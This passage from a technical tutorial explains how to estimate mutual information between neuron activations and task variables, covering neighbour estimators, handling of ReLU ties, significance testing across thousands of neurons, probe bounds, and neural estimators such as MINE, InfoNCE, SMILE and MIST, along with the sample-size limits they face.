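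The KSG estimator uses the same neighbour distance to estimate H(T), H(Y) and their joint entropy, which removes much of the error. Estimating the three entropies separately would involve a different distance for each, so their errors would not cancel when combined.

In the authors' simulations, the estimates for independent variables averaged within about 0.001 nats of zero for every distribution they tried, though they have no proof that this always happens. Averaging so close to zero is an important advantage over the plug-in estimate, but individual estimates for uninformative neurons still fall slightly above or below zero by chance.

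Increasing k makes the estimate less noisy but makes d larger, so the estimate misses more of the fine detail in the relationship. *Estimating Mutual Information* recommends a k of 2 to 4 for measuring the amount of information. For testing whether two variables are independent, it recommends a much larger k, up to about half the sample size, because the systematic error disappears when the variables are independent.

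The scale of the variables also affects the estimate, even though rescaling them does not change the true mutual information. If activations range over thousands and brightness ranges from 0 to 1, the activation almost always determines which inputs are neighbours. The authors suggest giving both variables the same variance and transforming very skewed ones. On one strongly skewed distribution, their method failed until they took logarithms of both variables.

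### Checking the estimator with Gaussian data

When T and Y are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the mutual information has an exact formula:

I(T;Y) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats

Jointly Gaussian variables with correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 have mutual information of 0.047, 0.22 and 0.83 nats. To check an implementation, the analyst can simulate as many such pairs as there are real inputs and compare the estimate with the exact value. An estimate that is off by a factor of 1.44 usually means that the code mixes up bits and nats. Passing this test does not guarantee good results on real activations, which may be skewed or contain many exact zeros.

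### Ross's estimator for class labels

Class labels have no meaningful distances: for a digit classifier, a 3 is no closer to a 4 than to a 9. Ross's estimator therefore measures distances only between activations. For each input with label y:

1. Among the n(y) inputs with the same label, find the k-th nearest neighbour by activation and call its distance d.
2. Count the inputs of any class whose activations lie within d, including that neighbour, and call this number m.

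The estimate is

Î(T;Y) = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − ⟨ψ(n(y)) + ψ(m)⟩ nats

The estimator compares how common a class is among inputs with similar activations to how common it is in the whole dataset. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are sevens and k is 3. For one particular seven, the third-nearest seven is the sixth-nearest image overall. Sevens therefore make up half of the nearby images but a tenth of the dataset, a ratio of 5. This image would contribute ln 5, or 1.61 nats, if the estimator used logarithms, but it uses the digamma function, which gives 1.52. If the third-nearest seven were the 30th-nearest image, sevens would be no more common nearby than in the whole dataset, and the contribution would be close to zero.

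In Ross's tests, this method was more accurate than binning unless the analyst happened to guess the best bin size. As with KSG, k should be small. Neighbour estimators can fail when there are many dimensions, but a single neuron's activation has only one dimension.

The Gaussian formula does not apply to a discrete label, but *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be used instead. Five equally common classes are numbered 0 to 4, and the activations for class c are spread evenly between c and c + 2. Neighbouring classes overlap, so 80% of activations are consistent with two equally likely classes and the rest identify the class. The mutual information is log₂ 5 − 0.8, or 1.52 bits.

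### Exact zeros from ReLU

Both neighbour methods assume that no two activations are equal. ReLU neurons violate this assumption when they are silent on many inputs. Suppose a neuron is silent on 500 of the 1,000 images, including 60 of the 100 sevens. For a silent seven, the third-nearest seven is at distance zero, and so are all the other silent images. Ross's formula therefore counts 3 sevens among the 500 silent images instead of 60, and each silent seven contributes −3.0 nats instead of the correct ln 1.2, or 0.18 nats.

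Ties can also make KSG estimates far too high. If two neurons are both silent on more than three images, the third-nearest neighbour of such an image is at distance zero. No image can be closer than that, so both counts are zero. With 1,000 images, each image that leaves both neurons silent contributes 9.0 nats. Methods that estimate the entropies separately have a related problem. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, points out that duplicate values can make the estimated entropy infinitely negative.

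Gao and colleagues adapted the KSG estimator to data that mix repeated and continuous values. If the k-th neighbour is at distance zero, their method replaces k with k̃, the number of inputs that have exactly the same T and Y. Otherwise k̃ is equal to k. The counts n_T and n_Y now include inputs at exactly distance d, and the estimate is

Î(T;Y) = ⟨ψ(k̃) + ln N − ln(n_T + 1) − ln(n_Y + 1)⟩ nats

For the silent sevens above, k̃ is about 60 instead of 3, and each image contributes about 0.17 nats, close to the correct value. With discrete labels and no ties, the method gives nearly the same results as Ross's in large samples. The distance between different labels should be larger than any difference between activations, so that images of different digits never count as neighbours just because their label numbers are close.

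Gao and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, their estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows and k increases slowly with it. They also tested it on an equal mixture of Gaussian pairs with a correlation of 0.9 and pairs with only four possible values. Of the five methods they compared, only theirs became more accurate as the sample grew.

A simpler remedy is to break the ties by adding random noise to the activations. *Estimating Mutual Information* recommends noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ and reports satisfactory results. Gao and colleagues found that adding noise worked poorly in several tests, but at least some of their noise was far larger. In one test, raising its standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.7 changed the accuracy considerably. For a discrete label, very small noise should do little harm. It scatters the silent images within a tiny interval, so the proportion of sevens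 among a silent image's neighbours still reflects their proportion among all silent images. The noise must be much smaller than the real differences between activations, but large enough for the number format to represent. Low-precision formats can also create ties among positive activations. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has only 128 values from 1 up to 2.

For a ReLU neuron and a class label, the analyst can also avoid the problem by splitting the information into two parts. Let Z be whether the neuron is on or off. Then

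I(T;Y) = I(Z;Y) + P(on) × I(T;Y | on)

Inputs on which the neuron is silent add no term because their activations are all the same. The analyst can estimate the on/off part with a two-row table, and the other part by applying Ross's method only to the inputs on which the neuron fires. This second part is the amount of information that the on/off approach alone would miss.

### Testing thousands of neurons

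When an analyst tests thousands of neurons, some uninformative ones will have high estimates by chance. For binned estimates, the standard result behind the G-test describes how large these values are likely to be. If the activation and the label are independent, 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (R − 1)(S − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, which gives the same bias as the Panzeri-Treves formula.

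For uninformative neurons, 10 classes and 1,000 images, the distribution gives these plug-in values:

| Bins | Average | Exceeded by 5% of neurons | Luckiest of 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0065 bits | 0.012 bits | about 0.024 bits |
| 10 | 0.058 bits | 0.074 bits | about 0.10 bits |

Correcting the bias does not solve this problem. Even if the layer carried no information about the label, the highest estimate with ten bins would still be about 0.04 bits after the correction, and the ten highest would all be positive.

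The chi-square approximation requires independent inputs and reasonably full cells. A common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five per cell. In the example, ten equal-count bins and ten balanced classes give ten images per cell, but a neuron that rarely fires can leave many cells nearly empty. It is then safer to use a permutation test, which also works with neighbour estimators:

1. Compute the neuron's estimate with the true labels.
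2. Shuffle the labels B times and compute the estimate each time.
3. Count the shuffled values that are at least as high as the original, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value, which tells the analyst how often an uninformative neuron would do this well by chance.

*Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* (Constantinou, Gonzalo Cogno and colleagues, 2016) counted a brain cell as informative only if its estimate exceeded all 100 shuffled values. An uninformative neuron has about a 1 in 101 chance of passing such a test. That is fairly strict for a few dozen cells, but about 99 out of 10,000 uninformative neurons would pass.

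One solution is to limit the chance of even a single false positive. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 10,000 neurons gives 0.000005, and a p-value that low requires about 200,000 shuffles per neuron. Another method needs fewer shuffles. It applies the same shuffled labels to every neuron and records only the highest estimate in the layer. After 1,000 shuffles, the analyst keeps the neurons whose estimates with the real labels exceed 95% of these maxima. This method also accounts for similarities between neurons' activations, because shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged.

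If some neurons have higher shuffled values than others, for example because they reach more bins, most of the maxima will come from them. To correct for this, the analyst can first convert each estimate to a z-score by subtracting the mean of that neuron's shuffled values and dividing by their standard deviation. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* (Bale, Ince and colleagues, 2015) used z-scores from 1,000 permutations to compare recordings with different numbers of trials and cells. A z-score measures the strength of the evidence rather than the amount of information, so doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the z-score even if the true information stays the same.

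Analysts who can accept a few mistakes often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected proportion of uninformative neurons among those selected. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the M p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Choose an acceptable rate q, such as 5%.
3. Find the last position i in the list at which the p-value is no higher than q × i/M.
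4. Select all the neurons up to that position.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 neurons have p-values of 0.005 or less. Even if every neuron were uninformative, only about 50 would pass this threshold by chance, so no more than about 5% of the selected neurons should be false discoveries. With only 1,000 shuffles, however, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001, and the procedure cannot select any neurons unless at least 200 reach that value. The 5% limit assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, which may not be true of neurons in the same layer.

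A significant result can still represent very little information. Ross notes that if two variables are even slightly related, a large enough dataset can make the p-value arbitrarily low, while the mutual information estimate converges to its true value. With 100,000 images instead of 1,000, the highest estimate among 10,000 uninformative neurons would be only about 0.001 bits with ten bins. A neuron with 0.002 bits would then be highly significant, although it would remove less than a thousandth of the uncertainty about the digit.

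## Estimators for many neurons at once

Several neurons together can carry information that none of them carries alone, but the estimators for single neurons do not extend well to groups. Ten on/off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns of activity and 100 neurons have about 10³⁰, so nearly every cell in a table of counts would be empty. Neighbour methods such as KSG work in a few dimensions, but *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) notes that traditional estimators often fail beyond about ten. Most estimators for groups therefore train a model that generalises from the patterns in the sample to similar ones. Below, T is the list of all activations in the group, and the estimate is one value for the group, not a score for each neuron.

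### A probe's loss as a lower bound

If Y is a class label, the analyst can train a probe on T and calculate a lower bound from its loss. The probe gives each class a probability, q(y|t), and its cross-entropy is the average surprise of the correct label, −log q(y|t). No probabilities can have a lower average surprise than the true ones, p(y|t), for which the average is the conditional entropy H(Y|T). Replacing H(Y|T) with the cross-entropy therefore gives

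I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

The shortfall is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities, p, and the probe's, q. KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) when the data follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are the same.

Suppose a probe classifies ten equally common digits with a cross-entropy of 0.9 nats, the unit most software uses for the loss. That is 1.30 bits, and the digit's entropy H(Y) is 3.32 bits, so the neurons carry at least 2.02 bits about the digit.

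The loss has to come from held-out data. A large probe can memorise its training images and reach a loss near zero, which would put the estimate near the full 3.32 bits even if the labels were random. On held-out images the bound holds on average for any probe, although a small test set adds random error.

The bound depends on a probe's cross-entropy, which accuracy alone doesn't determine. Suppose two probes make the same predictions and are right 90% of the time. The first assigns each prediction a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits. Its cross-entropy is 0.79 bits, which gives a bound of 2.54 bits. The second assigns each prediction 99.9%, and its confident mistakes raise the cross-entropy to 1.31 bits and lower the bound to 2.01 bits. Recalibrating the second probe on separate data would recover most of the difference without changing its predictions.

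A weak probe can also miss information completely. In the earlier synergy example, the class is positive if exactly one of the two neurons is on and negative otherwise. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, does no better than chance on this pair, so its bound is 0 bits. A probe with a small hidden layer can learn the rule and give a bound of 1 bit. A low value may therefore mean that the neurons carry little information or that the probe cannot extract it.

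*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that analysts should use the best probe they can train, because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. Researchers who prefer simple probes worry that a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. The paper rejects this distinction because, if encoding means mutual information, a probe can succeed on new data only by using information in the activations. The argument is sound for Shannon mutual information, but an analyst may want a different quantity, such as the information a simple probe could extract.

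### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a quantity for this purpose. Its motivating example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is of little use to someone who cannot break the code. For a chosen family of probes, V, the usable information is

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

Here H_V(Y|T) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can achieve from the activations, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can achieve without them. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the pair of neurons in the synergy example has 0 bits of usable information but 1 bit of mutual information.

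Usable information differs from mutual information in two other ways. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that it depends on the direction of prediction, so predicting Y from T can give a different value from predicting T from Y. Processing T can also increase its usable information about Y, whereas the data processing inequality prevents any function of T from having more mutual information with Y than T has. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this increase does not violate the inequality, because processing makes existing information easier to extract without adding any.

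This makes usable information suitable for comparing layers. Shannon's quantity cannot distinguish them if, as in Geiger's argument, every layer carries the full 3.32 bits about the digit. A linear probe may still extract 1 bit from the first layer and 3 bits from the last, which would show that the network has made the digit easier to read. Such a result is meaningful only if the family of probes is stated. A probe trained on limited data may also fall short of the best one in its family, so the held-out estimate tends to be too low even for usable information.

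The same calculation works for individual inputs. The definition in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) amounts to dividing the correct label's probability with the activations by its probability without them, then taking the log. If a probe raises the probability of "7" from 10% to 80% for a particular image of a 7, the value is 3 bits. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the value is −1 bit. Listing the negative cases can reveal a type of image that the neurons represent poorly.

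To see what one neuron adds to a group, an analyst can train one probe with that neuron and another without it. The drop in cross-entropy estimates the conditional mutual information between the neuron and Y, given the rest of the group. In the synergy example, adding the second neuron lowers a nonlinear probe's loss by one bit, although that neuron alone carries no information about Y. Unlike a single probe's loss, the difference between two losses does not give a bound. If the probe without the neuron is poorly trained, the neuron will seem to add more than it does.

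### From probes to critics

Some task variables are continuous, such as an object's position, or have many dimensions, such as the activations of another layer. A model that predicts a probability density for Y still gives a lower bound, with H(Y) replaced by its continuous counterpart, the differential entropy h(Y). h(Y) is usually unknown, but Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) note in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the information different variables carry about the same Y can still be compared, because h(Y) is the same for all of them. If one group of neurons predicts position with a loss of 1.2 nats and another with a loss of 0.7, the second group's bound is 0.5 nats higher.

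Another option is to estimate h(Y) with a second model. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) explores this approach and acknowledges that the difference between the two cross-entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, because either model can have the larger error.

Variational estimators train a critic instead of modelling Y. The critic is a network that takes an activation pattern t and a value y of Y and returns a score, f(t,y). It is trained to distinguish true pairs, in which t and y come from the same input, from shuffled pairs, in which they come from different inputs and are therefore independent. The more easily a critic can distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones, the higher the mutual information.

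The Donsker-Varadhan bound makes this precise:

1. Write r(t,y) = p(t,y) / (p(t)p(y)) for the ratio of the probability of a pair among true pairs to its probability among shuffled ones. Mutual information is the average of ln r over true pairs, in nats.
2. Take any critic and multiply the probability of each shuffled pair by e^f. Divide by Z, the average of e^f over shuffled pairs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a new distribution, q = p(t)p(y)e^f / Z.
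3. The KL divergence between the true pairs and q is the average of ln(p(t,y)/q) over true pairs, which is I(T;Y) − ⟨f⟩_true + ln Z.
4. This divergence cannot be negative, so

I(T;Y) ≥ ⟨f⟩_true − ln ⟨e^f⟩_shuffled

The two sides are equal when f is ln r plus any constant.

The neuron that fires on 90% of positive inputs and 10% of negative ones carries 0.368 nats (0.531 bits) of information about the label. A pair is a match if the neuron fires and the label is positive, or if the neuron is silent and the label is negative. Matches make up 90% of true pairs and 50% of shuffled pairs. A critic that scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise gives a bound of 0.9 − ln((e + 1)/2) = 0.28 nats. Raising the score for a match to 2 gives 0.366 nats, and the best score, ln 9 (about 2.2), gives the full 0.368. A score of 4 overstates the evidence and lowers the bound to 0.27.

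### MINE and NWJ

MINE, which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, trains the critic to maximise the Donsker-Varadhan formula. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of true pairs.
2. Shuffle the values of Y to make a batch of shuffled pairs.
3. Compute the formula on the two batches.
4. Adjust the critic's weights to increase the result.

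Step 3 takes the logarithm of a sample average, which is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. MINE subtracts this term, so its estimate tends to be higher than the bound it is meant to approximate. Poole and colleagues therefore describe the estimate as neither an upper nor a lower bound. The small batches also bias the training gradients. Belghazi and colleagues reduced this bias by averaging the shuffled term over successive batches.

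NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm. Since ln Z is never greater than Z/e, replacing one with the other gives a weaker but still valid bound:

I(T;Y) ≥ ⟨f⟩_true − ⟨e^(f−1)⟩_shuffled

Both terms are now simple averages, so on fresh data the estimate for a fixed critic is a lower bound on average, even in small batches. However, the critic also has to learn the right constant, since the bound is exact only for f = 1 + ln r. In the example, the critic that scores 2 for a match and 0 otherwise gives 0.26 nats with this formula, compared with 0.366 for Donsker-Varadhan.

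The larger problem with both methods is variance. Suppose Y has 1,000 equally common values and the activations identify it exactly, so the mutual information is 10 bits. Only one shuffled pair in 1,000 has matching values, but those rare pairs determine the entire shuffled term. About 88% of batches of 128 contain none at all. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that, even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n shuffled pairs is at least

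(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true value in nats. With 128 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.12 nats if the true value is 1 nat, and at least 1.07 nats if it is 5. MINE has the same limit in large samples. Both are therefore practical only when the information is low or the batches are very large.

### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE turns the task into a multiple-choice test. For each activation pattern in a batch of K true pairs, the critic has to pick out the matching Y from all K values in the batch. The estimate is

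Î(T;Y) = (1/K) Σᵢ ln [ e^f(tᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(tᵢ,yⱼ) ) ]

This estimate equals ln K minus the cross-entropy of the multiple-choice test, so it resembles the probe bound with K equally common classes. Poole and colleagues proved that its average is a lower bound on the mutual information. Its variance is low because the true pair's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which keeps a few extreme scores from dominating.

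The denominator also limits the estimate to at most log K, because even a perfect critic cannot make the fraction larger than K. With a batch of 128, the limit is log₂ 128 = 7 bits, whatever the true mutual information. Each doubling of the batch raises the limit by only 1 bit. An analyst can train the critic on small batches and evaluate it on a larger one, since the best critic does not depend on the batch size.

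An estimate can be too low well before it reaches the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved a tighter limit. If the true value is I bits, InfoNCE cannot on average exceed

I − log₂( 1 + (2^I − 1)/K )

For a true value of 2 bits, this gives 1.19 bits with K = 4 and 1.93 bits with K = 64. For a true value of 7 bits and a batch of 128, it gives 6.0 bits, which is 1 bit below the ceiling. An analyst who gets an estimate of 6 bits from a batch of that size should therefore use a larger batch.

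Ryu and colleagues propose InfoNCE-anchor, which adds the option that none of the candidates is the true partner. Ordinary InfoNCE only compares candidates with each other, so adding the same amount to all their scores changes nothing. The extra option fixes the scale of the scores, so a well-trained critic approximates ln r itself. The analyst can then estimate the mutual information by averaging the critic's scores over true pairs. This estimate avoids the ceiling but is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

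### SMILE

SMILE, which Song and Ermon introduced, reduces MINE's variance by limiting the scores of shuffled pairs:

Î(T;Y) = ⟨f⟩_true − ln ⟨clip(e^f, e^−τ, e^τ)⟩_shuffled

The clip function replaces values below e^−τ with e^−τ and values above e^τ with e^τ. A small τ gives a stable but more biased estimate, and a very large τ recovers MINE. Abdelaleem and colleagues used τ = 5.

Clipping can push the estimate above the true value. In the example with 1,000 values, the correct score for a match is ln 1,000, or 6.9. With τ = 5, the formula counts each matching shuffled pair as e⁵ ≈ 148 instead of 1,000, so the shuffled term is too small. Even with unlimited data and a perfect critic, the estimate would be 12.7 bits instead of 10.

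The critic also needs a separate training objective, because the clipped formula limits the scores of shuffled pairs but not those of true pairs. A critic trained to maximise the formula could therefore raise the estimate indefinitely. According to Ryu and colleagues' overview, SMILE trains the critic to classify individual pairs as true or shuffled, and uses the clipped formula only for the final estimate.

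### Joint and separable critics

The choice of critic is partly independent of the choice of formula. A joint critic feeds t and y into one network. A separable critic uses one network to turn t into a list of k numbers, g(t), and another to turn y into a list h(y) of the same length. The score is their dot product:

f(t,y) = g(t) · h(y)

A joint critic needs 128² = 16,384 passes through the network to score every combination in a batch of 128, while a separable critic needs 256 passes, followed by multiplications that take little compute. Poole and colleagues found that joint critics generally gave better NWJ estimates, while InfoNCE was less sensitive to the choice. Separable critics also suit variables of different kinds, such as activations and images, because each variable can have its own type of network.

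The length k limits how complex a relationship a separable critic can represent. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend starting with k = 1 and increasing it until the estimate stops rising. The value of k at which the estimate levels off also suggests how many dimensions the neurons and the task variable share.

A critic of any design can memorise its training pairs, just as a probe can. The Donsker-Varadhan, NWJ and InfoNCE bounds are guaranteed to hold only for averages over the true distribution, so an estimate computed on the training sample can be far too high.

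### Normalising flows

Generative estimators model how the data are distributed and calculate the mutual information from those models, whereas critics learn the ratio r directly. The simplest generative estimator trains separate models of T, Y and the pair, then averages ln( p(t,y) / (p(t)p(y)) ) over the data. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) explains that this estimate can be badly biased, because the model of the pair usually implies a different distribution for T than the model trained on T alone.

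Normalising flows offer a way round this. A flow is an invertible network that turns complicated data into data with a simple distribution, usually Gaussian. Invertible maps of T and Y leave their mutual information unchanged, so the analyst can calculate it after the transformation:

1. Train one flow on the activations and another on Y, so that their outputs together are as close as possible to jointly Gaussian.
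2. Find the canonical correlations, ρᵢ, which are the correlations between the best-matched directions in the two sets of outputs.
3. Compute I = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²) nats.

For example, two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9 share 0.83 nats. Cubing one of them lowers the correlation to 0.70, and the Gaussian formula then gives only 0.33 nats. A flow that learns to take the cube root recovers the original 0.83 nats.

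The formula is exact only if the outputs are jointly Gaussian, and making each variable Gaussian is not enough. Suppose T is Gaussian and Y equals T with a random sign. Both variables already look Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so if the flows leave them unchanged, the estimate is zero, even though T determines the absolute value of Y. More flexible versions replace the final Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians, which can describe more relationships but makes the calculation harder.

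A flow must also have as many outputs as inputs, so a flow for 4,000 neurons has 4,000 outputs. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that flows therefore do not reduce the number of samples needed. Exact zeros from ReLU cause problems for flows too. If the data are already close to Gaussian, an analyst can apply the formula directly, without training a flow.

### Diffusion models

MINDE estimates mutual information with diffusion models, which many image generators use. A diffusion model adds noise to data in small steps and trains a network to reverse the process. The network learns the score, which is the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. This score is a list of numbers and is unrelated to a critic's score.

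MINDE compares the scores for true pairs, s_true, with those for independent pairs, s_shuffled, at every level of noise:

I(T;Y) ≈ ∫ ½ g(u)² ⟨ ‖s_true − s_shuffled‖² ⟩ du

Here u is the time since the process began, g(u) is the rate at which it adds noise, and the average is over true pairs with noise added. If T and Y are independent, the two scores are identical and the integral is zero. If the activations contain information about an object's position, the best way to remove noise from that position depends on them, and the difference between the scores adds to the estimate.

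MINDE avoids the average of exponentials that makes MINE unstable, does not have InfoNCE's ceiling, and does not assume a Gaussian relationship. Errors in the learned scores can bias the estimate in either direction. Foresti and colleagues also describe InfoBridge, a related method whose formula is exact if the network is perfect, whereas MINDE's formula is an approximation.

The main disadvantage is that the analyst has to train a diffusion model for each combination of neuron group and task variable, then evaluate it at many noise levels. This much computation may be reasonable for a few layers, but not for thousands of candidate groups.

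### Compressing the data first

Thousands of activations may vary together in only a few ways that matter for Y. Latent methods therefore compress T and Y into a few numbers each, then estimate the mutual information between the compressed versions. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, LMI, which trains a network to compress the data while losing as little mutual information as possible, then applies KSG to the result.

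The compressed variables cannot share more information than the originals, by the data processing inequality. Errors in the second step can still make the estimate too high, but the usual risk is that compression discards something relevant. Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that compressing each variable independently can miss what the two have in common. For example, if most of a layer's variation reflects an image's brightness and only a faint pattern reflects an object's position, a method that keeps the strongest variation would lose the position.

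Abdelaleem and colleagues instead compress both variables while training the critic. In their Variational Symmetric Information Bottleneck (VSIB), each encoder turns an input into a small Gaussian cloud instead of a single point, and the critic receives random points from these clouds, Z_T and Z_Y. Training minimises

penalty(Z_T) + penalty(Z_Y) − β Î(Z_T;Z_Y)

where Î can be InfoNCE, SMILE or another neural estimator. The penalty is the KL divergence between each cloud and a standard Gaussian. In one dimension, a cloud with mean μ and variance σ² costs ½(σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. A standard Gaussian costs nothing, while a narrow cloud with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.01 costs 3.8 nats.

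The penalty discourages the encoders from giving every training example its own precise location, which is how a critic memorises a sample. The penalty is weak, though, because the experiments used β = 512. At that setting, an increase of only about 0.007 nats in the estimated information offsets an average penalty of 3.8 nats.

VSIB is most useful when combined with SMILE, which has no ceiling but tends to overestimate when the information is high. In simulations with a true value of 8 bits, SMILE's overestimate grew with sample size, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, and SMILE with VSIB stayed close to the true value. The paper recommends starting with InfoNCE. If the estimate approaches InfoNCE's ceiling, the analyst can increase the batch size or switch to SMILE, with or without VSIB. If InfoNCE and SMILE clearly disagree, the paper recommends SMILE with VSIB.

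### Estimators trained in advance

All the neural methods described so far train a new model for every dataset. MIST, which Gritsai and colleagues released in November 2025, is trained once. It takes a whole dataset of pairs as input and outputs an estimate of the mutual information between the paired variables.

One estimator is a transformer trained on 625,000 synthetic datasets to predict mutual information from a sample. The datasets were made by applying invertible transformations to simple distributions, so their true mutual information is known. The transformer accepts datasets of different sizes and dimensions, and its estimate does not depend on the order of the pairs. A second version predicts quantiles, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which give an interval as well as a single estimate.

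Training took less than four hours on one graphics processor, and each new estimate needs only one pass through the network. This speed helps when comparing thousands of small groups of neurons.

MIST has no theoretical guarantee, and its accuracy depends on how closely the new data resemble its synthetic training data. The training datasets had 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions, and the MIST paper recommends compressing larger variables to fewer than 32 dimensions first. It also warns that MIST cannot predict values outside its training range and may perform poorly on discrete data. Class labels are discrete, so MIST is a poor substitute for a probe in most studies of specialised neurons. It is better suited to continuous task variables, such as position or brightness.

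Gritsai and colleagues used MIST's internal representations to measure how far a dataset lay from the training data, and found that errors tended to be larger at larger distances. An analyst can use this distance to decide when to try another method.

### Choosing an estimator

Foresti and colleagues compared neighbour, variational and diffusion estimators on synthetic data and images, and found that each type beat the others in some settings. For a class label, a probe is nearly always the simplest choice. For other task variables, the choice depends mainly on how much information the analyst expects to find and how many estimates they need.

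| Family | Type of Y | Direction of bias | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Class label | Too low on held-out data | One classifier | Default for class labels |
| MINE | Any | Either; unstable when information is high | One critic | Low information and large batches |
| NWJ | Any | Too low on average; unstable when information is high | One critic | Low information, when a valid bound matters |
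| InfoNCE | Any | Too low; cannot exceed log K | One critic, K² scores per batch | First choice for continuous Y with information well below log K |
| SMILE | Any | Often too high when information is high | One critic | InfoNCE is near its ceiling |
| SMILE with VSIB | Any | Either; smaller than SMILE's in the authors' tests | One critic with two random encoders | InfoNCE and SMILE disagree |
| Normalising flows | Continuous | Either, depending on the fit | Two invertible networks | Smooth data with a fairly simple relationship |
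| Diffusion (MINDE) | Continuous | Either, depending on the learned scores | A full diffusion model | High information, ample data and few estimates |
| Compression, then KSG (LMI) | Continuous, many dimensions | Usually too low | One compression network | A relationship that needs only a few dimensions |
| MIST | Continuous, up to 32 dimensions | No guaranteed direction | One pass, after training in advance | Many small datasets similar to its training data |

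## How many samples are needed, and how to tell that an estimate has failed

An estimator produces a number even when the sample is too small, and a bad estimate can look as precise as a good one. The sample size needed depends mainly on how many activations the analyst considers together and how much information they carry about Y. Far fewer samples may be enough if the activations have a simple relationship with Y.

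### Growth with the number of neurons

Without assumptions about how activations relate to Y, each region of activation space needs its own samples, because samples from one region provide no evidence about any other. Abdelaleem and colleagues give a simple version of this argument. If each variable has a range of A and the smallest details of the joint distribution have size a, an accurate estimate requires many more than (A/a)^D samples, where D is the total number of dimensions. When the details are a tenth of the range, (A/a)^D is 1,000 for three activations and 10 billion for ten.

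The same growth rules out tables of counts for large groups of on/off neurons. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, avoid the problem by assuming that, for a given stimulus, whether one neuron fires does not depend on whether the others do (conditional independence). D neurons and S stimuli then require only S × D firing probabilities. For 100 neurons and ten digits, that means 1,000 numbers instead of about 10³¹. The bias scales as S(D + 1)/(2N), so doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles it.

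Li and colleagues applied this method to the activity of 8,991 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse watching gratings in 32 orientations. The orientation label had 5 bits of entropy. On average, 63 randomly chosen neurons halved the uncertainty about the orientation, and 613 provided within 1% of the 5 bits.

Assuming that neurons are independent within each class can make an estimate too high or too low. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and each fires on 90% of positive inputs and 10% of negative ones. The pair carries 0.531 bits, the same as either neuron alone, but the estimate is 0.74 bits because the method counts the neurons as independent evidence. In the earlier synergy example, where the class is positive when exactly one of two neurons is on, the estimate is 0 bits instead of 1 because each neuron fires equally often in both classes. The assumption also failed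 on some of the real recordings, where it did not reproduce the strong correlations among 53 neurons in a salamander's retina.

### The log N limit

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can guarantee a high value from a small sample without such assumptions. Their theorem covers every procedure that turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose the bound is correct with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the distribution of the data. Then, for N of at least 50, there is a probability of at least 96% that the bound is no higher than

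2 ln N + 5 nats

For 10,000 samples, this limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits. Doubling the sample raises it by only 2 bits.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. Suppose an analyst draws 10,000 values of a variable and they are all different. The variable might have infinitely many possible values or only 10 billion equally common ones. The sample cannot distinguish these cases, because even with 10 billion values the chance of any repeat among 10,000 draws is only about 0.5%. In the second case, the variable's entropy is about 33 bits, and its mutual information with any other variable cannot exceed that. A procedure that guaranteed at least 40 bits of mutual information from this sample would be wrong in that case.

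*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a related limit of log N for lower bounds on KL divergence, and concludes that a high-confidence lower bound of I nats needs about e^I samples. These results contradict a theorem in the original MINE paper, which said a much smaller sample was enough. McAllester and Stratos found the error in its proof.

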